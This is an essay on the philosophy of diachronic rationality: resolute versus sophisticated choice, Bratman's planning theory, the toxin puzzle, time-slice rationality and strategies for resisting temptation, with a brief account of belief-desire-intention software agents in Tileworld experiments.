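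Buchak thinks the dispute depends on what an agent is. We might think of a person as a series of time-slices, each of which is the agent at one moment, treated as a separate chooser. A time-slice can influence later ones only in the ways she might influence other people, such as by offering incentives or limiting their options. Rhoda's time-slices are then like two people who end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. This is unfortunate, but neither has chosen badly. If we instead think of the chooser as the person who lasts through time, it is odd for her to treat her own later choices as fixed, and she should settle on a whole course of action and follow it.

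Buchak does not decide between these views, but she argues that a critic cannot both insist on sophisticated choice and count the better course as available. This seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who says that Ulysses could have had 10 and also tells him to treat his later choice as fixed.

The economist Mark Machina proposed a way for agents like Rhoda to keep to their plans without acting against their preferences. He argued that the risks an agent has already run can still affect what she prefers. When Rhoda hears that the ticket is among 90–100, she can still see the remaining eleven tickets as part of the original draw, in which the safe option guaranteed her $1 million, rather than as a new lottery. She will then still prefer to play safe. McClennen's resolute agent, by contrast, may have to act against his preferences at the time.

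Someone who accepts separability will ask why tickets that can no longer win should matter. This is much the same dispute as the one over independence, so Machina's proposal is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts independence. The proposal also doesn't help Ulysses, because the song changes his preferences directly.

### Rabinowicz's wise choice

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends a middle position for agents like Rhoda, which he calls wise choice. A wise agent uses backward induction, like a sophisticated agent, but rejects separability. She allows that the rational choice at a later point may depend on what she has done, could have done, or planned. To predict her choice at that point, she asks what she now prefers on the supposition that she has reached it with that history.

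Rhoda would ask what she prefers, supposing she has accepted the news, planned to play safe, and learned that the ticket is among 90–100. If she still prefers the safe option, she can accept the news and the bonus, but if she prefers the risky option, she should refuse the news. So wise choice does not guarantee her the 100.5. It also differs from resolute choice in allowing that the best course may depend on whether she has to make one decision or several.

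Rabinowicz considers whether wise choice is just sophisticated choice with a fuller description of the outcomes, so that "$1 million, as planned" and "$1 million, against my plan" count as different prizes. He finds that this reduction is possible but has drawbacks and limits. A more serious restriction for our purposes is that a wise agent predicts her later choices from her present preferences. Ulysses now prefers to sail on, even on the supposition that he is listening to the song, so he would conclude that he is safe without the ropes. Wise choice avoids the most implausible part of McClennen's view, since it never requires an agent to act against her preferences. But although it solves Rhoda's problem, it does not solve the problem of people facing temptation.

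### Which of these agents is ideal?

An agent who satisfies the axioms and whose preferences never change does equally well whether she chooses naively, sophisticatedly or resolutely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond showed that a sophisticated agent can plan to follow whichever path she thinks best at the outset only if she fully obeys expected utility theory. This supports the picture of the ideal agent as someone who is never tempted and could listen to the Sirens unbound and sail home without effort.

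But this is no guide for Ulysses, whose preferences will change. Verbeek remarks that telling people not to have unstable preferences assumes more control over our preferences than we typically have, and is out of place in a theory meant to be neutral about what people want.

If rationality applies only to what an agent does at each moment, an ideal agent can be tempted every day. She foresees the temptation accurately and arranges outside constraints, such as ropes or bank transfers. The encyclopedia takes this view, but notes that some people would not call Ulysses an exemplary agent, because he does worse over the whole voyage than he could have. For those who judge the whole voyage, the ideal agent keeps to her plans and has less need of ropes. That view is more plausible for Rhoda than for Ulysses. Rhoda prefers the safe option with the bonus to the safe option without it both before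 and after the news, whereas Ulysses disagrees with his earlier self about where to steer. A saver who relies on an automatic transfer could be perfectly rational on the sophisticated view, but on the resolute view she is making sensible arrangements for a weakness that an ideal agent wouldn't have.

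## Whether an ideal agent needs intentions and plans

Resolute choice gives plans an authority that they lack in expected utility theory. An agent that satisfies the four axioms has beliefs and preferences, and at each moment it takes the option it ranks highest. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum describes this as the orthodox view of instrumental rationality before his fellow philosopher Michael Bratman challenged it. On the orthodox view, a saver who can see on the 28th that the transfer is best doesn't need the decision she made on the 1st. If she can't see that it is best, it is unclear why the earlier decision should count. Bratman argues that because people have little time to think and a lot to coordinate, intentions do a job for them that desires and beliefs cannot.

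### What an intention adds to a desire and a belief

Before payday, the saver may want both to save £200 and to buy a coat that costs £200. She can reasonably want both even if she can afford only one, but she can't sensibly intend both. An intention is a commitment to act, so it settles what she is going to do, whereas a desire is only something she weighs in deciding. An intention is also more than a prediction, since she may expect from experience that she will buy the coat without having decided to.

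According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), plans settle questions about the future, raise problems about how to carry them out, and filter the possible solutions. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who plans to feed a family of four for a weekend. Once she has decided on pasta for Saturday and salad for Sunday, she has to work out how to get the ingredients, and she can ignore the music shops while she does so. Her plan is only partial, since it includes buying cheese but doesn't specify how many grams, or whether to put the pasta or the oil in the trolley first. The plan came from her earlier deliberation and now limits what she has to deliberate about.

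Bratman holds that several norms govern plans. Consistency requires that an agent could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true. If the saver has £300 left for the month, she can't plan both to save £200 and to spend £150 on a concert. Means-end coherence requires her to intend whatever she believes she must now intend to reach her ends. If she believes that she can save only through a new account and that today is her last chance to open one, she must intend to open it today or give up her plan to save. Stability requires her to keep a plan unless something gives her reason to reconsider it.

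A person can reopen a plan without changing it. Cariani imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical, and then hears that a favourite artist will play near her home in Washington. She might well reconsider the weekend and still go to New York. If she chooses the concert instead, consistency and coherence require further changes, such as cancelling the hotel.

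Some philosophers doubt that these norms have any force of their own. Niko Kolodny suggests that a concern for coherence as such would be a concern for "psychic tidiness". Bratman accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why an agent should obey the norms in a particular case, and he adds an argument from self-governance. Others, including David Velleman, think that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that the dispute hardly matters to someone designing an agent, who only needs to know what role intentions play. It doesn't matter much here either, since we can ask whether an ideal agent needs anything that plays that role.

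### An agent who can rethink everything

Bratman uses the term "frictionless deliberator" for an imaginary agent who can deliberate instantly and with full information whenever she likes. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) uses this agent to separate three difficulties of acting over time. People can do only so much at once, they have limited time and information for deliberating, and their preferences and values may change. Ferrero's frictionless deliberator has stable values and faces only the first difficulty.

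Suppose an ideal agent wants a wooden boat, which will take her ten days to build. Each morning she works out in an instant what it would be best to do that day. If she forgot overnight that she had decided to build a boat, it would make no difference, because her preferences and the half-finished hull would lead her to the same conclusion. She can order timber for Thursday without a plan, because she can work out now what it will be best to do that day and predict that she will do it. If oak and pine are equally good, she can't predict this way which she will use. But once she has bought the oak, it will usually be better to use it.

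Plans then seem to be a tool for agents with limited powers of thought, much as a shopping list is a tool for people with limited memories. An ideal agent could make plans but would gain nothing from them.

Ferrero replies that some activities need a kind of unity over time, however well the agent can think. In a "temporally unified" activity, the agent takes each step because she understands and approves of the whole, and she expects to take the later steps for the same reason. Ulysses tied to the mast doesn't meet this condition, because the ropes keep him on course against his will. Nor does someone who only responds to whatever is in front of her. Ferrero concludes that an agent who is partway through such an activity and intends to complete it must believe that she will keep approving of it until the end, provided she still has the ability and opportunity. She can also satisfy this requirement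 by giving up the activity.

On the third day, for example, the boat builder fits planks as part of building the boat, and they are worthless unless she finishes it. If she expected to lose interest by the fifth day, she could not coherently intend to build the boat. So on the third day she needs an intention that covers the work through the tenth, but she need not have had it on the second. Ferrero accepts that a frictionless deliberator has no need to retain intentions, so in his reply he defends intentions about the future but not the stability that matters most to Bratman.

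A decision theorist could object that the builder needs only a preference for having the boat and a forecast of what she will do on later days. That may be enough to get the boat built. For Ferrero, though, it matters that the builder makes this forecast because she can rely on her later self to see the point of the work, and so doesn't need restraints or rewards to keep that self working.

Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer a different reason for attending to the whole of an activity. In an example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing will prevent her from finishing, but enough of them will. More thinking power wouldn't help her, because she is right about each second. To finish the memo, she has to stop in time, although there is no particular second at which she must stop.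 Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that she can do this without having planned when to stop. A frictionless deliberator may therefore need to pursue goals that extend over time, but she could do so without committing herself in advance.

### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists tested part of Bratman's theory in software. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for agents with limited resources, of a kind now known as belief-desire-intention agents. As Cariani describes it, the program stores beliefs, desires, intentions arranged into plans, and a library of known plans. Before deliberating, it normally discards any option that conflicts with its current plans. A "filter override" lets it deliberate about a conflicting option that seems important enough, as the concert in Washington might, though it need not choose that option.

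The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the program might as well deliberate about everything. It will therefore make mistakes, because a quick check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated world for experiments on such agents. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes, while the grid changes in ways the robot cannot predict. They hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the environment.

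Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. They varied how quickly the world changed relative to the agent's speed and how long the agent took to plan. They measured each agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

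The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent much of its time reconsidering plans that were still good. But the cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly, because it could abandon a hole that had disappeared and turn to a new one, while the bold agent kept to its old plan.

These results fit Bratman's claim that commitment helps agents for whom thinking takes time and effort, and they also show that the right amount of commitment depends on the circumstances. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would be much like a frictionless deliberator and would lose nothing by reconsidering at every step. Pollack and Ringuette similarly thought the filter might be redundant if deliberation were extremely simple. The experiments tested how to respond to a changing world. Because the agents always wanted points, the results have no bearing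 on what an agent should do when its own preferences change.

Cariani argues that when software should reconsider remains an open question, because brute computation won't solve every kind of planning problem, such as knowing when to change the subject of a conversation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. The traveller to New York might reconsider because she loves the artist, before comparing prices, journeys and everything else she cares about.

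### When to leave a decision alone

People face the same question. Ferrero compares an intention that someone has kept from an earlier time to a summary of her past reasoning. She can rely on it without remembering the reasons, much as she relies on old beliefs. He proposes that an agent ought to keep such an intention if

- she takes her resources for deliberating to be scarce
- she has the intention from an earlier time and trusts her memory of it
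- she takes it to be still warranted.

He makes an exception for an agent who adopts another intention that she thinks equally well supported.

The agent can judge whether an intention is still warranted by asking whether she is in a better position to decide now than she was when she formed it. She need not repeat the original reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of keeping a summary. If the saver made her budget at home with her bank statements in front of her, she is probably in a worse position when she is standing in a shop. Even if her position is better, thinking again or undoing what she has already done may be more trouble than the likely improvement is worth.

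Ferrero leaves powerful temptation for another occasion, but Holton's account of resolutions deals with it directly. On his view, it is rational to have a tendency not to reconsider a resolution when faced with the desires it was meant to defeat. But an agent should be ready to reconsider if circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or if keeping it would cause great suffering, as it might for the man who resolved to go without water.

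Holton's rule concerns whether to reopen a question, which helps answer the objection that resolute choice can be akratic. A saver who is tempted by the coat but doesn't reconsider hasn't changed her judgement, so she can make the transfer without acting against it, even if reconsidering would have led her to favour the coat. She can also remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it without reopening the question.

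This solution works only in a narrow range of cases. If the saver reconsiders and sincerely concludes that the coat is best, the rule no longer protects her from akrasia. Her judgement might also change without deliberate reconsideration, in one of the ways Holton describes. And an agent may know that she would decide better this time by thinking again. Holton can say that a good habit sometimes leads to a bad result, but she may reasonably ask why she should follow the habit when she can see that the result will be bad.

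Holton's rule also matters for the frictionless deliberator. If her values are stable, reconsidering can do her no harm. But if her preferences change as Ulysses's do, then when she hears the song, she will work out instantly and correctly that steering for the rocks best satisfies her new preferences. By her earlier preferences, she would do better not to reconsider. An agent whose preferences change would therefore still need resolutions even with unlimited powers of thought, and if she could not stop herself from using those powers, she could not follow the rule at all.

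### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which an agent can profit just from having an intention. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once she has been paid, she is free to change her mind about drinking the toxin and keep the money. But she may not arrange outside incentives, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make herself forget the terms.

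| What she does | Money | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink, then drinks | $1 million | One day |
| Intends to drink, then does not | $1 million | None |
| Never intends to drink | Nothing | None |

Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But she can see tonight that by tomorrow afternoon drinking will bring her only the illness, because she will already have the money or have missed her chance. If she is sure she won't drink the toxin, she presumably can't intend to drink it, so the second row is unavailable to anyone who foresees that they won't drink.

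Her preferences never change, unlike those of Ulysses. The frictionless deliberator seems to be in the worst position, since she will certainly think again in the afternoon and see that she has nothing to gain by drinking. An agent who could settle the question tonight would be richer. Commitment therefore seems useful even when time and information are not scarce.

David Gauthier argues that it is rational both to form the intention and to drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and McClennen think that a rational agent acts on whichever way of deliberating best serves her concerns. If she always chooses whichever action is best from then on, she earns nothing here. If she is willing to keep to a plan that she did well to adopt, she gets the outcome in the first row of the table.

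Bratman disagrees, although he thinks plans have authority. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he holds that an agent who plans rationally must suppose, at least implicitly, that she may rationally carry out each step when its time comes. She can't suppose this about drinking the toxin if she should choose in the afternoon from the options she then controls, because getting the money will no longer be one of them. Bratman's no-regret condition can support keeping a plan in the face of temptation, but it doesn't support drinking, because she won't later regret not drinking.

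Velleman's objection to judging a way of choosing by its results applies to this argument too. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man, Moe, opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but when Moe then invites the robber to kill his children, what he says is still irrational. Similarly, someone who superstitiously feared that the money was cursed unless she drank the toxin might easily form the intention to drink it and collect the $1 million. Her superstition would be profitable, but drinking the toxin would still be foolish.

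### Can rational choice theory win the million?

Critics of rational choice theory use the toxin puzzle to argue that the theory is self-defeating, because people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than followers of some rival theory. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, defends the theory by arguing that people who follow it can sometimes rationally intend to drink the toxin. He agrees with Gauthier that we should judge an intention by the total payoff from forming it and acting on it. But he denies that forming the intention to drink is always rational, because this depends on how well the agent can control her intentions.

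Fumagalli first makes the sacrifice smaller. Suppose the billionaire pays $1 million to an agent if she intends to give back $1 of it the day after. Giving back the dollar will gain her nothing, so on Bratman's view she cannot rationally intend to do it. Fumagalli finds this absurd because the intention would leave her $999,999 better off.

He then considers people who have little control over their intentions. Suppose that an agent has one chance in a thousand of managing to form the intention to drink, that the effort of trying is as bad for her as losing $100, and that the illness is as bad as losing $1,000. Trying has an expected benefit of

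0.001 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $999,

which is well above its cost. However small her chance of success, some prize would be large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Fumagalli concludes that people's difficulty in forming such intentions is a fact about their psychology and does not show that the intentions are irrational. He gives a similar answer to the objection that people cannot keep track of the earlier stages of a long decision. Sometimes the effort costs more than it is worth, but not always. An ideal agent, who can form and revise intentions instantly and at no cost, faces neither problem.

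Someone who agrees with Bratman can accept much of this. It may well be rational to try to acquire an attitude that would itself be irrational, just as it was rational for Moe to take the drug. The case of the single dollar is more troubling, but it appeals to us partly because most of us would hand over a dollar out of gratitude or to keep our word. Fumagalli answers that we can raise the amount until it outweighs such motives. But as the amount rises, it becomes easier to believe she has no good reason to pay. He admits that Bratman's side looks plausible when she would have to return most of the million.

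His defence is also less convincing for ideal agents than it first appears. An agent who can revise her intentions instantly can drop her intention to drink as soon as she has been paid. She will keep it only if she thinks in the afternoon that the payoff of the whole course still matters, which is the point in dispute. Fumagalli says that his opponents beg the question when they call drinking irrational because it brings no further benefit, but they can fairly make the same objection to his appeal to the total payoff. Many defenders of rational choice theory accept separability and would not recognise the theory he defends as theirs.

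### Whether rationality makes demands across time

Bratman and Gauthier disagree about when an earlier plan should affect a later choice, but both think it sometimes should. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this. He defends what he calls time-slice rationality, the view that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns an agent at a single time. Refuting this view would require finding a requirement that someone could break over a period without doing anything irrational at any moment in it.

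Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, sets out the main argument for Hedden's view. Acting rationally seems to mean doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective. A plan someone made last week is part of that perspective only if she remembers it. If she has forgotten the plan, she can't use the advice "follow the plan you made last week". She can use the advice "follow the plan you now believe you made", but that refers only to her present beliefs.

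Ferrero accepts much of this. Someone who intends to catch a flight and then forgets about it isn't incoherent in the way she would be if she still intended to catch it but refused to leave the house. Both of his own requirements concern attitudes an agent has at one time. The boat builder must have a present belief about her future approval, and the saver must rely on an intention that memory has preserved. He thinks rationality has a lot to do with time, but doubts that it directly requires our attitudes at one time to match those at another.

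Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend to do something later, remain confident throughout that one's reasons adequately support this intention, and yet abandon it when the time comes. This requirement rules out some changes of mind that no requirement on a single moment would exclude. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't rank one above the other. Suppose he decides to stay and later leaves to fight. Each decision rests on something he values, but Bratman faults the switch because it breaks the connections between plans and actions by which a person governs his life over time. He compares these with the connections between people who are acting together.

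Ferrero objects that if the young man has considered everything, including what he would lose by switching, and still finds neither option better, he has adequate reason to choose either. Staying merely because of the effort he has already put in would be the sunk-cost fallacy. A general policy of keeping to decisions makes sense, because someone who kept switching would waste much effort and might never accomplish anything, but that doesn't make every switch irrational.

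If Hedden is right, we need another explanation of why some changes of mind look foolish. Doody compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She slightly prefers the beach and expects to go on preferring it, so she puts a $50 voucher in box B. A moment later she would rather ski, and she takes box A without the voucher. In the second show, she prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise, and everyone knows the ranch has a five-in-six chance of being in box B. She puts the voucher there, then learns that the ranch is in box A and takes that box instead.

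Both contestants could have had the holiday they chose plus $50, yet the first seems irrational and the second only unlucky. Doody attributes the difference to our desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. We depend on cooperating with others, and people prefer partners who are predictable and don't lose bets. The first contestant could have taken box B and appeared to have wanted the beach all along. The second could not have hidden her bad luck. On this account, the first contestant goes wrong at a single moment, when she neglects something she cares about at the time.

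Doody's theory seems to imply that Sartre's young man should look foolish too if he joins the army, finishes his training and goes home. Doody replies that the stakes are too high for appearances to matter much, that months pass between his decisions, and that the choice may change the kind of person he wants to be. These differences are sensible, but a theory that can appeal to so many factors could explain almost any reaction.

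There may be a simpler explanation of the game shows, which Doody also discusses. When two choices come seconds apart, we tend to assume the contestant could have settled both at once. If she could, putting the voucher in one box and planning to take the other would have been a mistake from the start. This explanation doesn't depend on her wanting to impress anyone. It also helps explain why agents who, by stipulation, care only about money still seem irrational when they pay to swap two things and then pay to swap them back. Doody can only advise us not to trust our intuitions about such agents.

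Our more forgiving reaction to the young man doesn't settle the dispute either. Sarah Moss takes such reactions to favour Hedden, because they are hard to explain if there is a general ban on changing one's mind. But Doody cites Jennifer Carr's point that someone can be irrational without being to blame, so a defender of Bratman can say that the young man broke a real requirement and we excuse him for it. Whoever is right, an agent with complete and stable preferences would never be in his position. It would keep to a plan as long as the plan was best, and would not need a rule against switching between options it could not rank.

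## Whether resisting temptation is instrumentally rational

The saver can't count on wanting the same thing on payday that she wanted on the 1st. If she spends the £200 on payday, she frustrates what she wanted on the 1st and will want again a week later, but if she transfers it, she frustrates what she wants at the time. Instrumental rationality only requires her to choose good means to what she wants, and by that standard both choices look like mistakes.

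Thoma's (2017) *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives a clear example of the disadvantage of being unable to resist temptation. Someone wants to watch one episode of a TV show in her coffee break and then go back to work. Once she has watched it, she prefers to watch another. After the second, she wishes she had stopped at one.

| | Best | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
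| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After one episode | Two | One | None |
| After two episodes | One | None | Two |

A sophisticated agent foresees that watching one episode will lead to watching two. She prefers none to two, so she leaves the TV off and has a dull break, even though at every point she prefers one episode to none. She is a better example than Ulysses of what McClennen had in mind, because her earlier and later selves share this last preference.

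### Judging the way an agent deliberates

Gauthier argues that we should assess ways of deliberating by how well they serve an agent's preferences. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it, even if another act would serve her preferences better at that moment. Philosophers call this a two-tier argument.

Thoma begins the argument with David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each prefers helping one another to harvesting alone, but would most like to get help without giving any. The farmer whose crop ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both work alone.

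The farmers could do better if the first farmer could sincerely promise to help. Gauthier therefore proposes that an agent should keep an assurance if keeping it leaves him better off than he would have been without giving it. A farmer who follows this rule gets help and then gives it, which he prefers to harvesting alone.

The same rule seems to work for the TV viewer if we replace the assurance with a resolution. Without a resolution, she would have watched nothing. When she wants a second episode, she still prefers one to none, so under the rule she should stop.

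Thoma objects that the farmers' preferences stay the same, but the viewer's change. Before the break, the best way for her to deliberate leads her to watch only one episode. After that episode, she would prefer a way of deliberating that let her plan on two and watch both. Gauthier's rule is best by her earlier preferences, but she needs a reason to follow it after those preferences have changed. Gauthier came to doubt that the rule extended to temptation, because we don't regard our past selves the way we regard other people.

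Gauthier also tried appealing to what he calls "vanishing point" preferences. The viewer wants a second episode now, but she may still prefer to watch only one tomorrow and on every day after that. A policy of acting on this preference would serve her better than always giving in. But by her present preferences, it would be better still to give in today and resist from tomorrow on. She could remind herself that people who make exceptions generally do worse in life, but she could make an exception to that too. Thoma points out that instrumental rationality doesn't require her to treat similar cases alike.

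### A bargain between time-slices

McClennen compares how each time-slice of the agent fares under resolute and sophisticated choice. The resolute viewer watches one episode, while the sophisticated viewer watches none. All the viewer's time-slices prefer one episode to none, so they all seem to gain from a bargain in which the earlier slice turns on the TV and the later one turns it off after one episode.

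Saving for retirement can involve many more time-slices. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes someone whose time-slices all want her to have a comfortable old age. Each would like the others to do the saving, because one small contribution hardly affects the total, but all prefer everyone saving a little to nobody saving. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooser does what is best by her own preferences and they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It can arise when she discounts hyperbolically, and so prefers to spend today and start saving next month.

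Whether such a bargain gives the tempted slice a reason to resist depends on what time-slices are. If they are separate agents, Thoma argues, the tempted slice never agreed to the bargain, because it didn't exist when the earlier one made the plan. The tempted slice is like a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and returns to find the rest done by his neighbour. He might want to return the favour, but if he cares nothing for kindness or custom, refusing wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

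If the slices are stages of one agent, she has changed her mind. Thoma remarks in a shorter essay that someone who has come to like driving has no reason to keep an old plan to avoid it. Even a real promise to another person may lapse in this way. If the neighbour comes to dislike the farmer and would rather harvest alone, the farmer no longer has to help.

Bratman objects that the earlier slice won't be around to respond if the later one breaks the bargain. This doesn't settle the matter, since people can keep promises to the dead, although those are promises they made themselves. To succeed, McClennen's argument would need a later slice that recognises the earlier resolution as its own, but whose new preferences don't replace the old ones. Thoma doubts that both conditions could hold at once.

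### A standard that moves with the temptation

Thoma thinks these arguments share a deeper problem. Her objection has four steps:

1. To judge whether an act or a way of deliberating is instrumentally rational, we need a standard, which must come from the agent's own attitudes at the time.
2. If her present preferences are the standard, it changes when they change. During the temptation it favours giving in, and it also favours any way of deliberating that lets her give in.
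3. If the standard is some set of underlying desires, which her preferences may misrepresent, those desires might change too. Resisting then fails to serve them for the same reason.
4. If the underlying desires are stable and favour resisting, she should resist simply because that serves them best. She doesn't need an argument about ways of deliberating or bargains.

The arguments therefore either fail or are mostly unnecessary. Thoma suggests that step 4 describes many temptations well. The viewer may care about her work and her enjoyment just as much as before, but lose sight of this when the first episode ends. Her preference for a second episode is then a mistake about what she wants, and rationality doesn't require her to act on it.

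A defender of McClennen could reply that an agent's past and future preferences should count along with her present ones, which would make resisting easier to justify. But an agent might not care about what she used to want or will want later, and instrumental rationality can't require her to serve ends she doesn't have. If the standard included all these preferences, it would also be stable, and we would be back at step 4.

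It is hard to know whether someone's underlying desires are stable. The philosopher Sarah Paul thinks the preferences a person has before and after a temptation have a better claim to represent her than the ones she has during it. But a brief preference is sometimes more accurate. Thoma discusses Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may represent what she cares about better than her resolution did. The saver's regret a week after payday is some evidence that she made a mistake, but we would need to know more about what she cares about to be sure.

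An unnecessary argument may still be useful. If the viewer temporarily misjudges what she wants, a rule such as "stop at one" could help her do what her underlying desires support. The rule doesn't make stopping rational, but she may be unable to stop without it. This role is more modest than the one Gauthier had in mind, and it doesn't undermine Thoma's objection.

Thoma allows an exception. Suppose the viewer's underlying desires permit her to rank two episodes above one, or one above two. If she moves between these rankings, she may end up watching nothing, which is worse than one episode on either ranking. A policy of sticking to one ranking would prevent this, so a two-tier argument can give her a reason to adopt it. Thoma considers this a special case, but it may be quite common, because few people's desires determine exactly how much fun now is worth how much security later. The argument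 still doesn't help the saver when she has only two options, because if her desires permit either ranking, spending the £200 is worse on only one of them.

### Ainslie's bundling

Ainslie suggests that people resist temptation by treating a choice as one of a series. On this account, a person can exercise willpower without acting against her present preferences.

Take again the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who prefers 30 units of a reward now to 100 in three days. Suppose that she will face the same choice every ten days and has to choose the same way each time. The values of the rewards in the series add up as follows:

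| Number of choices | Always the smaller reward | Always the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 25 |
| Two | 30 + 30/11 = 32.7 | 25 + 100/14 = 32.1 |
| Three | 30 + 30/11 + 30/21 = 34.2 | 25 + 100/14 + 100/24 = 36.3 |

By waiting, she loses 5 units of present value on the first choice but gains 4.4 on the second and 2.7 on the third, because those rewards are far enough away for her to prefer the larger ones. Over all three choices, she gains more than she loses. Bundling would make no difference to an exponential discounter, who already ranks every pair in the series the same way.

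Ainslie and Monterosso tested the idea on eight rats, which could have a smaller amount of sugar solution immediately or a larger amount after three seconds. In one condition, each choice produced a single reward, and in the other, the apparatus delivered the chosen reward three times in a row. The rats preferred the larger reward more strongly when rewards came in threes. This supports Ainslie's arithmetic, but the apparatus ensured that one choice settled all three rewards, whereas a person who waits today can still choose the smaller reward in ten days.

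She needs a reason to believe that today's choice settles the later ones. If it doesn't, her best course by her present values is to take the 30 now and wait on the other two occasions. This is worth 30 + 7.1 + 4.2 = 41.3, compared with 36.3 for waiting every time. The same exception caused trouble for Gauthier.

She might have good reason to think that giving in today would make her more likely to give in later. It could start a habit, or discourage her so much that she stops trying. Suppose waiting today would increase her chance of waiting on each later occasion by the same amount. In a series of three choices, the increase would have to be about 70 percentage points to justify waiting, which is a lot to expect from one choice. In a series of ten, about 32 points would be enough. Bundling is therefore more plausible for daily temptations than for those that come up only a few times in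 a life.

Today's choice might instead only indicate what she will do later. If she takes the 30, she learns that she will probably take it next time too. But if the choice has no effect on her later conduct, waiting just to get better news about herself seems like avoiding the doctor so as not to hear that she is ill. Some decision theorists think that what an act indicates can be a reason to do it, but many think that only its effects matter. The distinction between indicating and affecting later choices is less sharp on Ainslie's view, because people predict their own behaviour and react to the prediction. If she looks back at her record in ten days and decides that there is no point in trying, today's choice will have affected her later choice.

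Even then, she has to see the later choices as the same kind of choice as this one. She might take the 30 on her birthday without expecting to take it on ordinary days. People are good at finding such differences. Schwenkler mentions someone who has decided not to drink on weekday evenings and tells himself that a small glass of wine isn't really drinking.

Waiting serves her present preferences if she is right that today's choice affects enough of the later ones, and bundling then requires only ordinary instrumental rationality. If she is wrong, she may still benefit from believing it, but her willpower then depends on a false belief.

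### The person as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning to explain cooperation between people. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. In *Guard against temptation* (2021), the philosopher Natalie Gold applies this to a single person. A time-slice, meaning the person at one moment, can ask what the person who lasts through time should do, instead of what would be best for her now.

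In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold gives the example of Jo, who has two days to prepare for an exam. Each day of study costs her 3 units of enjoyment. On the day of the exam she gets 10 units if she studied on both days, 5 if she studied on one, and 0 if she rested on both. Over the three days, she gets a total of 4 if she studies on both days, 2 if she studies on one, and 0 if she doesn't study.

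Suppose each day's Jo cares about the others but counts her own experience double. In each pair in the table, the first number is the outcome's value to Jo on day 1, and the second is its value to Jo on day 2.

| | Studies on day 2 | Rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on day 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Rests on day 1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each of them does better by resting, whatever the other does, so Jo doesn't study at all. Yet both would prefer two days of study to none. If Jo identifies with the whole person on each day, she will see that two days of study give the highest total, and will study.

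Gold recognises that Jo wouldn't need team reasoning for this, because she would do the same if she cared equally about all three days. She would even study on the first day if she were certain to rest on the second. Gold finds this unrealistic, since people don't usually start a diet or a course of study unless they expect to continue.

She therefore changes the exam so that Jo needs both days of study to pass. One day of study now gives a total of −3, while two still give 4. Let p be the probability that Jo will identify with the whole person on day 2. If she identifies with it on day 1, she should study when

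4p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be greater than 3/7, or about 43%. This explains why confidence in one's later self matters. However, it assumes that Jo will rest on day 2 unless she reasons as a member of the team. By then, one more day of study would cost 3 and bring a benefit of 10. Jo would study even if she gave her own experience three times as much weight as her experience the next day. The example needs a Jo who cares very little about tomorrow, and it is less clear that people who merely favour the present need team reasoning.

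Gold also answers Thoma's dilemma about what time-slices are. She compares them to successive governments of one country. A new government can repeal its predecessor's laws, but both are supposed to act for the same nation. Similarly, the tempted slice's preferences replace the earlier slice's, but the judgement of the person as a whole stays the same. An intention is a plan that one slice leaves in memory for later slices that identify with the person. Remembering the plan may also encourage later slices to identify with the person.

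Team reasoning answers the complaint that the tempted slice never agreed to a bargain. If the slice identifies with the person, it treats her aims as its own and doesn't need to reciprocate. But then the person's judgement is the kind of stable standard that Thoma describes in step 4, and resisting is rational because it serves that standard. Team reasoning explains how someone might come to act on such a standard, but it doesn't explain why she must.

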